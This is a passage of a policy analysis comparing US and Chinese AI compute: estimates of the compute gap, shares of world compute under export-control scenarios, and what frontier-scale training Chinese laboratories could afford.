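Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's Carnegie Endowment paper with Teddy Tawil also contains a multi-year model, which estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years in each of ten countries, excluding China. The model accounts for building costs, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time needed to start operating, but it doesn't forecast any country's compute.

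Delay matters more than any other outside factor in the Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy model. Starting a year late costs an American data center $543 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. With an extra year's delay, the United States falls from second to fifth place among the ten countries.

The model still helps explain when a slowdown in US compute growth would appear. A typical large US project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation and roughly another year to reach full capacity. If local opposition or a shortage of grid connections stopped new approvals in early 2027, most of the effect on US compute would come in 2029 and 2030. The gap between US and Chinese compute in 2027 depends mainly on projects that companies have already started.

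Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is closer in form to Rhodium Group's work. In its first scenario, Washington tightens controls on chips, chipmaking tools and foreign data centers, and stops Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second scenario, Washington loosens the controls or leaves their gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, even though Chinese chip production is still weak.

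Anthropic does not forecast the amount of compute in either scenario, but it cites a study in which the United States has roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens access. This is close to Rhodium Group's 12x for 2027, though the two forecasts may count different chips. Distillation can also help a Chinese laboratory catch up without more chips, so a lead of 12 to 24 months doesn't correspond to any particular compute gap.

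Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, and the policies it recommends would restrict their access to chips and to its own models. This interest may have influenced which scenarios it chose. In those scenarios, the outcome is good if Washington adopts its recommendations and bad if Washington ignores them. It has no scenario in which Washington tightens controls and Chinese production still grows strongly, the case in which Rhodium Group's gap falls to 5x. The November rule has since adopted part of what Anthropic asked for on foreign data centers in May 2026.

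### Why estimates of today's gap range from 6x to 16x

Much of the disagreement about today's gap comes from what analysts include in China's compute. The next table divides the same US installed base, 27.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, by three versions of China's compute from the Institute for Progress figures.

| What counts as Chinese compute | Million H100e | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All accessible compute | 4.6 | 6.0x |
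| Only China's own stock | 3.6 | 7.7x |
| China's own stock without smuggled chips | 2.6 | 10.6x |

The same facts can thus support a gap of 6x, 8x or 11x. Counting US compute by owner would also widen the gap, because American companies own data centers in other countries. If they owned half of the compute outside the United States and China, the gap would rise from 7.7x to about 8.7x.

Several published estimates put US compute at about seven times China's. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of world compute is located in the United States and 10 percent in China, a ratio of 7.2. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity and that the gap is still widening.

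RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) puts the US share of total compute capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a gap of 6.4x. Rhodium Group's August study cites Epoch AI shares of 75 and 15 percent for April 2025, a gap of 5x. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also use Epoch AI data and give shares of about 75 and 14 percent for 2025, a gap of 5.4x. These estimates are for 2025, so they don't contradict a gap of 7x now.

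ChinaTalk puts China's access at about an eighth of world compute. If all other countries besides the United States together have a quarter as much compute as the United States, that share means the United States has 5.6 times as much as China, not eight times.

The estimate of 9x comes from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper by the research group Forethought, and applies to both AI research and the everyday use of AI. It matches the low end of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range of 9x to 12x. Ratios this large are easy to get by leaving out rentals and some smuggled chips, but they are harder to reconcile with the roughly one million H100e that Chinese firms already rented in 2026.

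Parrack's conclusions change considerably depending on whether the gap is 6x or 9x. Parrack calculates that, with a 9x gap, if China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China, or (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 in units of China's total compute. The same calculation gives 11 times as much for a 6x gap and 5 times as much for 3x, Rhodium Group's lowest gap for 2030.

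According to ServerNews, the 16x figure is the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American advantage in training compute alone. If the gap in total compute is 6x, American companies would have to devote 2.7 times as large a share of their compute to training as Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assigned about 23 percent of China's active pool to training, so the American share would be about 61 percent. That is possible, since American laboratories train much larger models.

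Comparisons of yearly additions give still larger numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of 25 to 1 in Nvidia's favor. This compares only one company from each country, and China also obtains Nvidia's chips. According to Rhodium Group, American AI companies spent 5 times as much on data centers as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and 10 times as much in 2025.

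Comparing single sites can be just as misleading. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centers has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But China could have many medium-sized data centers even if none came close to Colossus 2 in capacity.

The best estimate of the current gap in total compute is about 6x if Chinese rentals count, and 7x to 8x if they don't. Figures above 10x are appropriate only for narrower comparisons, such as training compute or yearly additions.

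### From a gap to a share of the world

A gap compares two countries, so finding China's share of world compute also requires an estimate for everyone else. Let k be the US–China gap and r the compute of the rest of the world as a fraction of the US total. If China has 1 unit, the United States has k and the rest of the world has k × r. China's share is therefore:

China's share = 1 ÷ (1 + k × (1 + r))

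The country shares from Rhodium Group, RAND and Carnegie give an r between 0.13 and 0.15. Epoch AI's newer chip estimates give the United States 72 percent and the rest of the world 18 percent, so r is 0.25. This value is the best to use because the estimates behind it are more recent and count chips wherever they end up. With the 7.2x gap from the same data, the formula correctly returns China's 10 percent share.

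The rest of the world could soon catch up a little. Rhodium Group reports that data center projects announced in India since 2025 would total nearly 20 gigawatts if companies built them all, and that the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia also have large plans. Total data center power gives a rough upper value for r. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts that power at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, more than 24 in China and about 31 in the rest of the world. Dividing 31 by 56 gives an r of about 0.55.

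Those power figures are a poor measure of AI compute. At 1.66 kilowatts per H100e, including the building's own power use, 24 gigawatts could run more than 14 million H100e, about four times China's estimated stock. Many of the data centers must therefore be used for other work, partly empty or equipped with inefficient chips. China's share of the world total is about 22 percent by power, roughly twice its likely share of AI compute.

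The table applies the formula to Rhodium Group's scenarios. The halfway rows are illustrative midpoints between its two policies.

| Scenario | Year | Gap | China's share (r = 0.13) | China's share (r = 0.25) | China's share (r = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | End of 2026 | 6x | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Transactional | 2027 | 7x | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Halfway | 2027 | about 9x | 9% | 8% | 7% |
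| Strict | 2027 | 12x | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Transactional, strong production | 2030 | 3x | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Transactional, weak production | 2030 | 5x | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Halfway, strong production | 2030 | about 4x | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| Halfway, weak production | 2030 | about 8x | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Strict, strong production | 2030 | 5x | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Strict, weak production | 2030 | 17x | 5% | 4% | 4% |

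With r at 0.25, China's share of world compute in 2030 ranges from 4 to 21 percent, compared with about 12 percent at the end of 2026. Most of the uncertainty comes from the gap, because the choice of r changes any single estimate by only a few percentage points.

These shares describe what Chinese firms can use, so the formula counts rented chips twice, once for China and once for the country where they are located. In the 2027 baseline, this double-counts 2.8 million H100e in a world total of about 86 million. Removing the duplicates raises China's share only from 10.2 to 10.5 percent.

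The error could be larger in a transactional scenario. Suppose the US total in 2030 is about 150 million H100e, as before, and 30 million are available to Chinese firms, including 20 million in American data centers. Rhodium Group's method gives a gap of 5x because it counts those 20 million on both sides. But non-Chinese customers could use only 130 million of the H100e in the United States, which is 4.3 times what Chinese firms have. Counting the 20 million once would raise China's share of world compute from 14 percent to about 15 percent.

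Moving a rented cluster from Malaysia to Texas would also raise the measured gap without reducing China's compute. Anyone comparing gaps before and after the November rule should check for such moves.

### A growing stock with a shrinking share

China's share falls whenever its compute grows more slowly than the rest of the world's. In the institute's baseline, China's accessible compute grows 1.9-fold during 2027. If the US total meanwhile grows 2.2-fold and r stays at 0.25, China's share falls from about 12 to 10 percent. To keep its share constant, China would need 10.3 million H100e, 1.5 million more than in the baseline.

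American investment can therefore affect China's share as much as an export rule does. If US companies installed a quarter less new compute in 2027, about 26 million H100e instead of 34 million, the gap would be 6.1x instead of 7x, and China's share would stay near 12 percent. An extra 1.4 million H100e for China, nearly two and a half times the number of H200s stored in Hong Kong, would change the gap by the same amount.

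American companies spent 10 times as much as Chinese companies in 2025, but in the 2027 baseline the United States adds only about 8 times as much compute as Chinese firms gain. Rentals help explain the smaller compute ratio, because they let Chinese firms use data centers that other companies paid to build. Differences in chip prices and installation dates also affect the comparison.

A country's share of world compute is also a poor measure of what its chips can do in absolute terms. In the strict scenario with weak production, China's share falls from 12 to 4 percent, while its compute nearly doubles from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100e. Chinese firms could serve far more users than they do now, even as American firms' advantage over them grew.

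### Which drivers matter most

The next table compares how much each channel could change China's accessible compute. Its 2030 figures use the US total of about 150 million H100e and the production ramps described above.

| Driver | Cases compared | Difference in 2027 (million H100e) | Difference in 2030 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals | None, or continued access | 2.8 | about 20 |
| Chinese production | Weak or strong ramp | 0.5 | about 21 |
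| Smuggling | Halved, or growing 1.6-fold a year | 0.5 | about 6 |
| H200 imports | None, or the Hong Kong chips in 2027 and the full cap by 2030 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In 2027, rentals matter most by a wide margin. A one-quarter reduction in American construction would come second, with the same effect on the gap as a change of 1.4 million H100e on the Chinese side. Production, smuggling and H200 imports are too close to rank with confidence, partly because smuggling estimates are so uncertain.

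By 2030, rentals and Chinese production are about equal. The rental figure is less certain because it is the difference between Rhodium Group's estimates for its two policies, minus the H200s that the cap allows. It assumes that American cloud companies would build enough capacity for Chinese customers and that Beijing would let its companies depend on them. The production figure depends mostly on CXMT's memory output.

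The pace of American construction still has a large effect on the gap in 2030. Whether it grows by 34 or 60 percent a year after 2027 changes every gap by a factor of 1.7. Chinese production has an equally large effect in the transactional scenario, where it determines whether the gap is 5x or 3x, and a larger effect in the strict scenario.

H200 imports rank last in 2030 because of the 50 percent cap. Extending that cap to Nvidia's Blackwell chips would move legal imports up the ranking, since the allowance would grow with American purchases.

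## What each scenario allows in frontier-scale training

Chinese companies can use about 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, but each laboratory controls only a fraction of that total, and many of the chips run models for users. A frontier-scale training run, meaning one about as large as the leading laboratories' biggest runs at the time, takes hundreds of thousands of fast chips working together for months.

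### How much computation a cluster delivers

The amount of computation in a training run is:

training computation = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data, results from other chips, and repairs. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would perform roughly 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

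Training with 8-bit numbers would double that, but most developers seem to prefer 16-bit numbers for their accuracy. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai and found only one model, MiniMax-M2, whose developer reported 8-bit training. The calculations below therefore use 16-bit speeds. At those speeds, 100,000 H200s need about 290 days for 10^27 operations, compared with about 145 days at 8 bits.

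Forty percent utilization is also generous. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on the H800, which has slower links between chips than the H100. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, they assume 5 to 20 percent because the model spends much of that time writing answers. At 25 percent utilization, the 100,000 H200s would perform only 2.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

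### How large frontier runs could become

OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The largest run that Epoch AI had previously identified was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. The record has only doubled in a little over a year, although training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Laboratories rarely publish these numbers, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

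OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it was getting quicker gains from post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Epoch AI expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

The table starts with a largest training run of 10^27 operations at the end of 2026 and projects the largest run in later years under two growth rates, yearly doubling and the older fivefold trend. It also shows how many H100e would complete each run in 100 days at 40 percent utilization.

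| End of year | Operations, doubling yearly | Chips needed (million H100e) | Operations, growing fivefold yearly | Chips needed (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10^27 | 0.29 | 1 × 10^27 | 0.29 |
| 2027 | 2 × 10^27 | 0.59 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 7.3 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^27 | 2.3 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 37 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 4.7 | 6.3 × 10^29 | 183 |

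The fivefold trend is possible in 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, at 1.5 million H100e, enough for 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. But by 2030 the trend would require more than the roughly 150 million H100e that Rhodium Group's scenarios imply for the whole United States.

Longer runs would help only a little. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, and that the longest runs will reach this limit around 2027. A laboratory that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a model trained in a very long run may be out of date when the run finishes. Even over nine months, the 2030 run on the fivefold trend would need 68 million H100e. Yearly doubling is the better assumption for 2030, and the rest of this analysis uses it unless stated otherwise.

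### The case for concentrating China's chips

Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals distract from the decisive question of whether China can put enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders. In his view, China doesn't need as much compute as the United States to do this, just as nuclear deterrence doesn't require parity.

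CSIS judges that China had enough chips to match the 100,000-chip training runs of the time, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips. It expects China's strategy of combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips to fail later, when one frontier model requires millions of chips.

The argument was strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the largest American user, had 1.74 million H100e at the end of that year. ChinaTalk counts 2.8 million across all Chinese firms, so a fully pooled Chinese effort would have had 1.6 times as much as OpenAI.

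That advantage has probably disappeared. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If its capacity grew in proportion, it would have about 5.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, slightly more than the total available to all Chinese firms.

CSIS also makes concentration look easier than it is by counting chips without adjusting for their speed. It estimates that China had about 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same two sources, legal imports and Chinese production, come to about 1.4 million H100e, so the average chip is worth about 0.3 H100e. A cluster of a million such chips would have roughly the computing power of 300,000 H100s.

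Legal imports matter more for concentrating compute in a single laboratory than their small share of China's total suggests. IAPS calculates that a laboratory with 280,000 H200s would match Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026. Those chips could also complete a training run almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's in 100 days. They would be fewer than half of the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. But the first deliveries were only about 10,000 chips per company, and the same run would take eight years with that many.

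### Users, experiments and rival companies

An AI lab can't put all its chips into one training run for long. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the R&D half goes to experiments, training data and models it never releases.

Denain and Wu measured what share of two Chinese companies' R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. They estimated the cost of each run from its computation, the chips' speed and utilization, and the hourly price of renting a chip. They then divided the total by the R&D compute spending that the companies disclosed when they went public, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

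| Company | R&D compute spending in about a year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares make it possible to estimate how many chips a full research program needs. If one 100-day run takes 10 percent of a laboratory's yearly R&D compute, the laboratory needs 2.7 times as many chips as the run uses, all working on R&D year-round. For a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, that is 0.8 million H100e. OpenAI had slightly more than that for R&D at the end of 2025, so the estimate seems realistic.

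The Chinese start-ups are much too small for this. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the middle of Denain and Wu's price range, MiniMax's budget would have paid for about 7,000 H800s for a year. If the company had used them all to train a single model at 40 percent utilization, it would have performed about 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. Its budget has probably grown since then, but OpenAI's has too.

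Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5x the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and assumes a much larger gap of 9x between the countries. The national gap is larger partly because the US has more big laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million.

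ByteDance is probably well ahead of the other Chinese companies. Everlyn and colleagues found that one company leases a fifth of China's data center capacity. They say the biggest tenant doesn't publish accounts, which suggests it is ByteDance, a privately held company. A fifth of ChinaTalk's total is 0.56 million H100e, about a third of what OpenAI had. This agrees well with Parrack's 3.5x, although data center capacity is only a rough guide to AI chips. ByteDance also needs many of its chips for TikTok's recommendations and its chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users.

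The gap would be wider if averaged over the five largest developers in each country. The American five averaged 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that was ten times the Chinese average, the five Chinese companies had about 120,000 each, or 0.6 million in total. ByteDance alone may have had nearly 0.6 million, so a tenfold gap is plausible only if its laboratory gets a small part of the company's chips.

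American laboratories are still growing quickly. Parekh (2026), in an earlier post also titled *AI*, reports that Anthropic's data center capacity will rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 9.5 in 2027. Anthropic alone would then have about 8 million H100e at the end of 2027, assuming 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, as the post's 2025 figures imply. That is nearly as much as all Chinese firms would have in the Institute for Progress baseline. Delays could reduce this estimate, and more efficient chips would raise it.

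### Mixed chips and separate sites

Pooling chips of different speeds can waste much of their computing power. In a common form of training, each chip processes different text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before any starts the next step, so the faster ones sit idle until the slowest finishes.

If a laboratory linked 100,000 H100s with 100,000 H20s and gave every chip the same work, the H100s would sit idle until the H20s finished. An H20 is worth 0.15 H100e, so the whole cluster would run like 30,000 H100s, much worse than the H100s alone. Giving the H20s less work would help, but even a perfect division would yield only 115,000 H100e. The H20s are better suited to generating the answers that reinforcement learning needs, because they have fast memory. They will become more useful to Chinese laboratories as reinforcement learning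 takes up more of training.

Distance between sites causes a similar problem. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange between two sites could involve 2 trillion bytes. A link carrying 10 terabits a second would transfer them in 1.6 seconds, and one carrying 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds. If the chips calculate for 20 seconds between exchanges, they would sit idle about 7 percent of the time with the fast link and almost 90 percent with the slow one. Engineers can compress the data or exchange it less often, though exchanging it less often may slow the model's learning.

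American developers have shown that training across sites can work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. CSIS says Chinese developers reportedly train across data centers too. The Chinese government's National Unified Computing Power Network is meant to pool compute across the country. Such a network can send separate jobs to whichever data center has free chips, but a single large training run also needs very fast links between sites.

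### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much Chinese-made compute is now in one place. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity in several steps:

1. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building. The type, size and number of units indicate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use.
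2. They excluded one of the three zones because it has too little cooling for dense AI servers. The four remaining buildings can power up to 286 megawatts of computers.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapor above the cooling towers and colored traces left by moving fans. Three of the four buildings were in operation.
4. They matched each building's opening date with the chips Huawei had sold about four months earlier. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

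These chips equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 7 percent figure comes from Cottier and Bye's estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's trends page now lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, which puts Horinger at 5.4 percent of its capacity. The uncertainty about Horinger's capacity is larger than the difference between those two percentages.

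At 40 percent utilization, the whole Horinger site would take almost exactly a year to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute, while Colossus 2 would take about 20 days. Horinger would take about 15 months if its 910Cs ran only as fast as in DeepSeek's tests.

Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Together, the three sites might have around 250,000 H100e, a little less than what is needed to train a model on GPT-6 Astra's scale in 100 days. They could complete the run in about four months if Huawei and the other owners used the sites for nothing else and linked them well.

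Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100e at the site in early 2028, after a new building opens with Ascend 950s. Meta's Hyperion data center should have 3.7 million by January 2028, 26 times as many. Power is one reason for the difference. Horinger's computers use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with less than 0.8 for an Nvidia B200 server. But China has plenty of electricity, so power probably limits the site less than chip supply does.

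Chinese companies may be able to use clusters larger than Horinger. ByteDance and others have rented large Nvidia clusters abroad, and smuggled chips may be in unidentified sites. CSIS suggests that China could hide big clusters in aluminum smelters or other industrial sites, where their power use would attract less attention. Horinger's cooling equipment was easy to see from space, but similar equipment at a smelter would be harder to interpret.

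### Training on Huawei chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can communicate directly with any other. According to SemiAnalysis, the system performs 300 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, almost twice as many as Nvidia's competing 72-chip system. Training a model like GPT-6 Astra in 100 days would take nearly 1,000 CloudMatrix systems, connected by a slower outer network. Cao (2026) reports in *Supernodes hold promise to break China's AI bottlenecks* that cost, power and scale remain obstacles for such systems.

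Chinese developers have had trouble training on domestic chips. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Huawei's hardware had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users with Western chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to train on Western chips when they can, though they can still use domestic ones at a higher cost.

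The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If each chip matched a 910C and the run lasted 100 days at 40 percent utilization, training would have taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's total and well short of the frontier.

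Huawei plans to link many more chips and improve its software, but Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3x in 2026 to 9x in 2028. Chinese labs will then need even more chips than their American rivals for the same training run, and more links between those chips.

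### What one laboratory could train in each scenario

The next table applies these estimates to Rhodium Group's policy scenarios. It assumes that the largest Chinese laboratory gets a fifth of the compute available to Chinese firms and uses half of that for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025. This is probably generous, because ByteDance's other businesses also need compute. The fourth column shows how much of a year's R&D compute one frontier-scale run would take, and the last column assumes that the laboratory keeps at least 40 percent of its R&D compute for experiments.

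| Scenario | All Chinese firms (million H100e) | Largest laboratory's R&D (million H100e) | Share taken by one run | Runs the laboratory could afford in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, transactional | 8.8 | 0.88 | 18% | Several (three) |
| 2027, halfway | about 7 | 0.70 | 23% | Two |
| 2027, strict | 5.1 | 0.51 | 31% | One |
| 2030, transactional, strong production | 50 | 5.0 | 26% | Two |
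| 2030, transactional, weak production | 30 | 3.0 | 43% | One |
| 2030, strict, strong production | 29 | 2.9 | 44% | One |
| 2030, strict, weak production | 8.8 | 0.88 | 146% | None |

No Chinese laboratory would have enough compute in any scenario for a full frontier-scale research program on OpenAI's pattern, in which the final training run takes about 10 percent of R&D compute. Such a program would require 1.6 million H100e in 2027 and about 13 million in 2030. The government could in principle reach the 2027 amount by pooling 18 percent of all the compute Chinese firms can use in the transactional scenario, or 31 percent in the strict one. In 2030 it would need a quarter of the total in the best case and more than the total in the worst.

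In the strict scenario with weak production, a single national project could still complete one frontier-scale run by using about half of all Chinese compute for 100 days, or a fifth for nine months. Beijing would have to take chips from companies that need them for paying customers, and engineers would have to make many sites and chip types work together.

In 2027, the strict scenario is less favorable to China than it appears in the table. A run of 2 × 10^27 operations needs 590,000 H100e for 100 days, four to six times as many as Horinger is planned to have at any point before 2029. A laboratory without large rented clusters would therefore have to spread the run across several sites or wait much longer for the result. If frontier runs grow fivefold in 2027 instead of doubling, one run would take 78 percent of the laboratory's R&D compute in the strict scenario and 45 percent in the transactional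 one.

Two of the 2030 scenarios give China about 30 million H100e, but they are not equally good for training. In the transactional scenario with weak production, about two-thirds of the compute is in American clouds, which have fast chips in very large data centers. In the strict scenario with strong production, most of it is Chinese-made chips in China. A Chinese lab could probably train a better model in the first scenario, but the US government could end its access. In the second, training would be slower and harder, but the US government could not directly stop it.

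American companies will also be able to do much more than one training run at a time. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the site could complete two runs of 2 × 10^27 operations in a month, or use the same compute to test hundreds of ideas.

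### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency in November 2026 that American laboratories lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months. Brookings puts the lag at several months or more. According to McGuire in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the strongest Chinese model in July was probably Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable.

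One can roughly convert a compute gap into a time lag by asking how long ago American runs were as small as Chinese runs are now:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth of frontier runs)

| Compute gap | Lag if runs grow fivefold a year | Lag if runs double each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x (leading laboratories) | 9 months | 22 months |
| 6x (all accessible compute) | 13 months | 31 months |
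| 10x | 17 months | 40 months |

The lag is as short as Wang reports only with the smallest gap and the fastest growth. Frontier runs have recently grown much more slowly than fivefold a year, so Chinese laboratories must be making up for a lot of missing compute in other ways.

More efficient training methods are one way to match an existing model with less compute. Researchers keep finding such methods, and a laboratory that trains later can use them from the start. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a laboratory nine months behind could match an older American model with 44 percent of the compute used to train it. American laboratories can use the same methods, so these savings make it easier to follow them but don't by themselves help anyone overtake them.

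Chinese laboratories also need fewer experiments because they can learn which ideas already worked elsewhere. If 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than final training runs, a competitor that knew exactly what to do could in theory repeat the result with a tenth of the compute. In practice, it would still have to solve many problems itself. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this effect in the spending data. MiniMax devotes a larger share of its R&D compute to final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

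Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, transfers some of what the original developer learned through expensive training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Kimi K3's release intensified the US policy debate. No published estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of better methods, so it is unclear how much Chinese progress would slow without distillation.

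Several forecasts point to a wider gap in 2027. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects a lag of up to nine months and attributes it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation. Companies such as Tencent have warned of slower training since the November rule.

Parrack estimates that a 3.5x compute advantage makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. At that ratio, a Chinese laboratory would make a little over six months of American progress in a year and fall almost six months further behind. By this rough calculation, a lag of six to nine months would grow to roughly 12 to 15 months by the end of 2027. The lag has not grown this quickly so far, which suggests that copying and shared ideas offset much of the difference in research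 speed.

A larger compute gap would have only a modest effect. Parrack's figures roughly fit a square-root relationship, in which four times the compute doubles research speed. If strict enforcement doubled the gap between leading laboratories to 7x, American research would be about 2.6 times as fast as Chinese research, and the lag would grow by seven or eight months a year instead of six. If distillation is now a major reason the lag stays small, ending it could therefore widen the lag more than a further cut in China's chips would.

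Chinese laboratories would lag even without export controls because they have less money. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Controls widen the gap by raising the price of compute and forcing companies to devote engineers' time to difficult hardware.

RAND predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and that the American advantage would lie in total compute. The prediction of parity looks premature, since Wang still sees Chinese models lagging by six to nine months in late 2026. The prediction about compute holds up better, because a Chinese company with a nearly equal model still needs chips to serve users, and with a sixth of the compute it can run far fewer copies.
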